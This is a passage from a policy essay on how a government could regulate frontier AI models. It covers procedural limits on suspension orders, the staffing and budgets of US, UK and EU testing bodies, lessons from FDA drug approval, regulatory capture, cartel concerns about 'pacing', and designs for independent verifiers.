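The law should also specify what happens when officials skip a required step. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the appeals court's view that hearing Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. On that reasoning, an official who has already decided never has to give the company a hearing. Congress could make an order void unless the company gets a hearing within a few days. But a hazardous model might then return to the market because an agency missed a deadline.

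Expiry dates help end orders that are no longer justified, without delaying the first order. But they do little against a short suspension at a damaging moment, such as the week of a launch, and an agency can renew orders out of habit. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would make habitual renewal harder. So would requiring a judge's consent after the first renewal, though an overworked agency might then let a justified order lapse.

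A ban on political criteria is probably the hardest limit to enforce, though it seems to answer the critics most directly. Two courts considered much the same dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon and reached opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive. Courts can apply a rule more easily if it concerns something they can observe. Under the proposed defence bill, for example, the refusal of contract terms can't justify a designation. Congress could also require an official who blocks one model to explain why comparable models remain available. The government would have to test those models too, so it would make sense to allow a few days for the explanation after an emergency order.

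These limits apply only to formal orders. When the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, it issued no order that could be published, appealed or allowed to expire, and Anthropic's promise to cooperate on future releases came out of a negotiation. Cato calls such pressure "jawboning", which means officials getting what they want by threatening to use powers they may not have. A statute can't stop officials from making requests, but it can make refusing less risky if companies know that any order that followed would need evidence of a catastrophic danger and a judge's approval within days.

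## Whether the state is competent, and who would write its rules

Legal limits on officials do little good if the officials can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano sets the condition of "a sufficiently competent state" but doesn't say how competent a state has to be. It would at least need staff who can test frontier models, with access to the models and to facts about how companies trained them. They would have to finish testing before the release or attack they were worried about. The state would also have to notice and correct its own mistakes.

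### What governments have now

In the United States this job falls mainly to CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from another government fund adds about $5 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in May that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, so $10 million pays for fewer than 30 of them and leaves nothing for computing power.

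The people CAISI does have are well regarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that Christiano himself is CAISI's head of AI safety. But nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department took it offline in June, and its findings apparently had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers fought out among themselves.

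CAISI also lacks stable leadership. In April the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had realised Burns once worked for Anthropic. His successor left after three months, and in November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI still had no permanent director.

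The state has become less able to correct its mistakes. In June, Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. AP confirmed in November that publication had stopped. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the ban was either partial or delayed. Without published results, outside researchers can't point out that a test was badly designed or that officials ignored it.

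The British institute is the best equipped of the three main government bodies. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. Transformer reports that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none from CAISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October.

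Even so, the institute can't compel a company to do anything, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. It also makes mistakes, as when its testers gave Mythos 5 access to the internet.

The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access to a model and seek its withdrawal, but The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted only 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models when those powers took effect. Before then, the Office had struggled to get access to Mythos. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Europe had learned of the Hugging Face breach "from a corporate blog".

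| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | Probably around 30 | Roughly 100 | 71 in two enforcement units, including the one for frontier models |
| **Yearly budget** | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| **Access to models** | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, often before release | Can demand it |
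| **Power over a release** | None | None | Can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The British budget in the table is calculated from AP's estimate that CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, and the American staff figure from Transformer's estimate that the British institute has more than three times as many people as CAISI. The European figure comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Politis expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would still leave the two units well short of the 160 supervisory staff that a report cited by Lawfare recommends by 2030.

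These sums are tiny compared with the costs at issue in the debate over regulation. If preventing a death is worth $14.2 million, a CAISI budget of $84 million would pay for itself by preventing six expected deaths a year. The British institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and some of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. More money would not solve everything, because a government can recruit a hundred people willing to turn down such offers but might not find a thousand.

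### Approving the dangerous and refusing the safe

A regulator can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. A more competent regulator makes both errors less often, while stricter rules reduce the first but increase the second. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are dangerous and that a test classifies both kinds correctly 90% of the time. The regulator blocks nine dangerous models and 99 safe ones, and lets one dangerous model through. A stricter standard might catch the tenth, but only by blocking many more safe models. If better testers raise the accuracy to 99%, the regulator catches nearly all the dangerous models and blocks only about ten safe ones.

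Officials usually get more blame for approving something dangerous than for blocking something useful. If a model helps someone kill thousands of people, investigators will find out who approved it. But if officials hold back a model that would have helped scientists find a cure a year earlier, the patients who die that year will never know that a release could have saved them. Officials therefore have a personal reason to refuse, even when a release would benefit the public.

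Drug approval in the United States is the best-studied example. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data, while the drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in other countries. Congress then replaced the FDA's blocking power with what the AI debate calls licensing, requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

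The number of new drugs fell from around 40 a year to about 16. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions, because the benefits they missed from new drugs were worth far more than the money they saved on useless ones.

Critics of that estimate pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and that other countries had seen one too. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) found that research productivity had fallen about twice as steeply in America as in Britain, which suggests that the law caused only part of the decline. Some of the missing drugs were also no loss. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the old rules and found that roughly 1,050 lacked evidence that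 they worked.

Later research suggests that the FDA is too strict with drugs for some diseases and too lenient with drugs for others. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, weighs the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, disease by disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best standard would allow a 24 to 28% chance. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it would allow 1.2 to 1.5%.

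The same method gives awkward results for AI. Suppose that delaying a safe model for 45 days costs $4.5 billion, at the $100 million a day used earlier. By this method, the regulator should delay any model with more than about a 1 in 3,200 chance of killing a million Americans. If the disaster would kill everyone in the country, the threshold falls to about 1 in a million. No existing test can measure such small chances, so an official who took the larger disaster seriously could justify delaying almost any model.

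AI also differs from medicine in who complains. Fable's users knew what they had lost in June, and Transformer reports that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed the Commerce Department to restore access. An AI regulator may therefore face more pressure to approve than the FDA did in the 1960s, at least for models that people already use. Patients later applied such pressure too, when AIDS activists protested outside the FDA in 1988 and won faster access to experimental drugs.

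### How companies come to shape the rules

The pressure to approve can also come from the industry. Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated companies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that capture is the normal result of regulation. It doesn't require bribery. Suppose an agency has to decide how developers must test whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

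1. The companies know most about the subject, because they have built the models and run the tests. IFP describes a large gap between what they know and what the government knows.
2. A company therefore proposes a procedure, usually the one it already follows. The agency has no better one and adopts most of it.
3. Somebody has to check the results. The company pays an outside evaluator, who would like to keep the contract, or the agency hires someone from the industry who may want to go back.
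4. The procedure costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% for one with $50 million, so the rule keeps out rivals whether or not anyone intended it to.

The first three steps are already visible. Companies have proposed rules for themselves. Anthropic's AEGIS draft would let developers pay the evaluators who check their models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. In a milder version from Google, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) proposes an industry-backed organisation that would set standards and verify voluntary audits. AP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI promote outside evaluation but can limit evaluators' access and stop using them.

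Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the influence of industry money on academic research, and nine the control of information. Seven thought officials defer to the companies because of their prestige, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

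The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that stresses the wrong goals, while libertarians usually fear strict rules that protect the leading companies. The interviews record what informed people believed in 2024 and don't measure how much the companies changed any law. But the history of the state laws fits the experts' worry better, since legislators weakened the bills to meet objections.

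### The charge that pacing would create a cartel

The libertarian fear became more prominent after September 2026, when Amodei called on companies and the government to "pace the frontier". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that this would let the leading companies spend less on training without worrying that competitors would overtake them. Several of them are losing money, so they would benefit from the savings. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, and Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. The magazine compares this to the 1930s, when the president of General Electric promoted trade associations that would keep prices high.

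The magazine also alleges financial ties between Anthropic and two evaluators. Those claims are unverified, and the economic argument doesn't need them.

That argument has some force. In the earlier game between two companies, a fine that made both pause also left both better off, which is what a cartel would want. A sincere company and a greedy one would therefore both ask for pacing, so the companies' support for it is poor evidence of their motives.

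Whether a pacing rule would create a cartel depends on its details. A cartel needs to restrict what its members sell and keep others out. If companies delay training new models but still compete on price with the models they have, customers lose some progress but still benefit from competition. If the agreement covers prices, or if a licence is hard for newcomers to get, it is fair to call the arrangement a cartel. The Next Web reports that developers ranked Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding leaderboard in July. Companies that slowed down together would struggle to raise prices while customers could switch to Kimi K3, but a pacing law that also banned Chinese models would remove that check.

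An exemption from competition law can also be narrow. The Cato Institute, which usually distrusts such arrangements, approved of a clause in the June draft of federal AI legislation that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. Congress could limit an exemption for safety talks in the same way and require a competition agency official to attend.

### Thresholds, conflict rules and lobbying

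Defenders of regulation reply that most current proposals exempt small companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a verification organization only for companies so large that a $20 million procedure would cost them at most 0.4% of revenue.

Amuse on X, a conservative opinion newsletter, accepts that the bill spares start-ups but thinks a shortage of assessors could still hurt challengers. If only three firms can do the work and each appointment takes nine months, the wait may matter more than the fee. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, review the market for assessors every year. The newsletter would prefer published waiting times and a right to take a completed assessment to another assessor, both of which would help at little cost.

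Conflict-of-interest rules deal with the third step of capture, but strict ones can exclude the people a regulator most needs. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the American job within days. Officials who sell their shares give up the financial interest but keep their expertise, whereas a ban on former employees would rule out much of the field. A waiting period before officials can return to the industry would be a reasonable compromise, though it would make recruitment even harder.

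Another reply is that companies often lobby against regulation, which they would be unlikely to do if it protected them. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets (quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)). This opposition is good evidence against the idea that the industry has a single plan to use regulation to keep newcomers out of the market. It is weaker evidence about any one rule, because a company can fight an expensive rule and support one that mostly burdens its rivals. Amuse on X cites reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing parts of the FRONTIER Act in September.

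### Three ways to supply the expertise

A government agency could do the testing itself. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. An agency can use classified information about weapons, and it doesn't depend on a developer for its next contract. Its main weaknesses are uncompetitive pay and exposure to politics. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that it is hard to recruit testers who could earn far more in industry. A White House can also quickly sideline the testers it already has, as CAISI's recent history shows.

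An agency can also have conflicting goals. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose purpose is economic growth, and CAISI's official duties include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State.

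Licensed verification organizations could pay higher salaries than the government. The Cato Institute also sees them as protection against an administration that invents a safety problem to punish a company it dislikes. But they fail if developers can choose and pay an assessor who is easy to please. Under the June draft, developers could choose among licensed organizations, and nobody could sue an organization over a model it had assessed unless the organization had engaged in wilful misconduct.

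The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants then polluted less.

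Congress could copy most of this by having CAISI assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. The method would be harder to apply to AI because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas an inspector can measure smoke again and get a clear answer. CAISI would also need enough skilled staff to repeat some of the tests.

The third design is an industry-funded body under federal oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one this summer, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could use industry staff and update its standards faster than Congress can pass a law.

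FINRA, though, enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its work. Frontier AI has no comparable federal law or agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support. An AI version would probably fail by setting standards that suit its largest members. If developers also needed its permission to operate, those members could keep out competitors, and the cartel charge would be much stronger. Google's proposal avoids that danger by making the audits voluntary, but a careless developer can skip them.

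Drug regulation shows that industry money can make a public agency faster. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and meet deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from faster approvals, and lost at most about 56,000 to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the study's data. The industry also negotiates the terms of the fees every five years, which gives it regular influence over its regulator.

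For frontier AI, verifiers who are assigned to developers and paid centrally look like the most practical of these arrangements, because they avoid government pay limits without letting developers choose their own verifiers. A public agency would still have to supervise them, as it would an industry body. Neither private design can replace a competent state, but either would reduce the number of testers the state needs.

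### What to do if the state falls short

By these measures, the United States doesn't yet meet Christiano's condition. One response is to regulate less, because officials who can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones will mostly make mistakes if they have the power to block models. But a government that lacks expertise sometimes acts anyway. In June the administration suspended two models with little apparent regard for its own testers. Limiting what incompetent officials do would therefore also require restricting powers they already use.

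Another response is to write simpler rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing, rather than particular models. They point to the government's lack of technical expertise. An agency that measures the computing power used to train a model has to decide, for example, whether to count failed training runs and the generation of artificial training data. Accountants already know how to check what a company spent, and only five to ten American companies would be large enough to matter.

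The duties could be simple too. An inspector doesn't need to be a leading AI researcher to check that a promised safeguard is switched on. Such a check might have caught the failure of Anthropic's biological classifiers much sooner. Simple rules will miss dangers nobody has listed, and companies may follow them without becoming much safer. But simple rules give officials fewer chances to make mistakes and less need to be brilliant.

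The third option is to build capacity first, as supporters of radical optionality propose. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle. The Cato Institute thinks a larger CAISI could help the industry, Kratsios agrees that it needs more resources, and OpenAI has asked for more money and support for it. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to make CAISI permanent. But the bill provides only $20 million a year, because a House rule caps spending in such bills. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million.

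After three years of flat budgets, "capacity first" could easily mean no regulation for a long time. The EU gave its AI Office powers before the Office had enough staff, and it sent its first formal demands within a month. Congress could similarly require reports, access for testers and basic security now, while it pays for more experts. Those duties would help the experts learn, since they can't become good at testing models they never see. Licensing, by contrast, would require officials to judge every new model. With about 30 people, CAISI would have to hold up releases for months or approve models it had barely examined.
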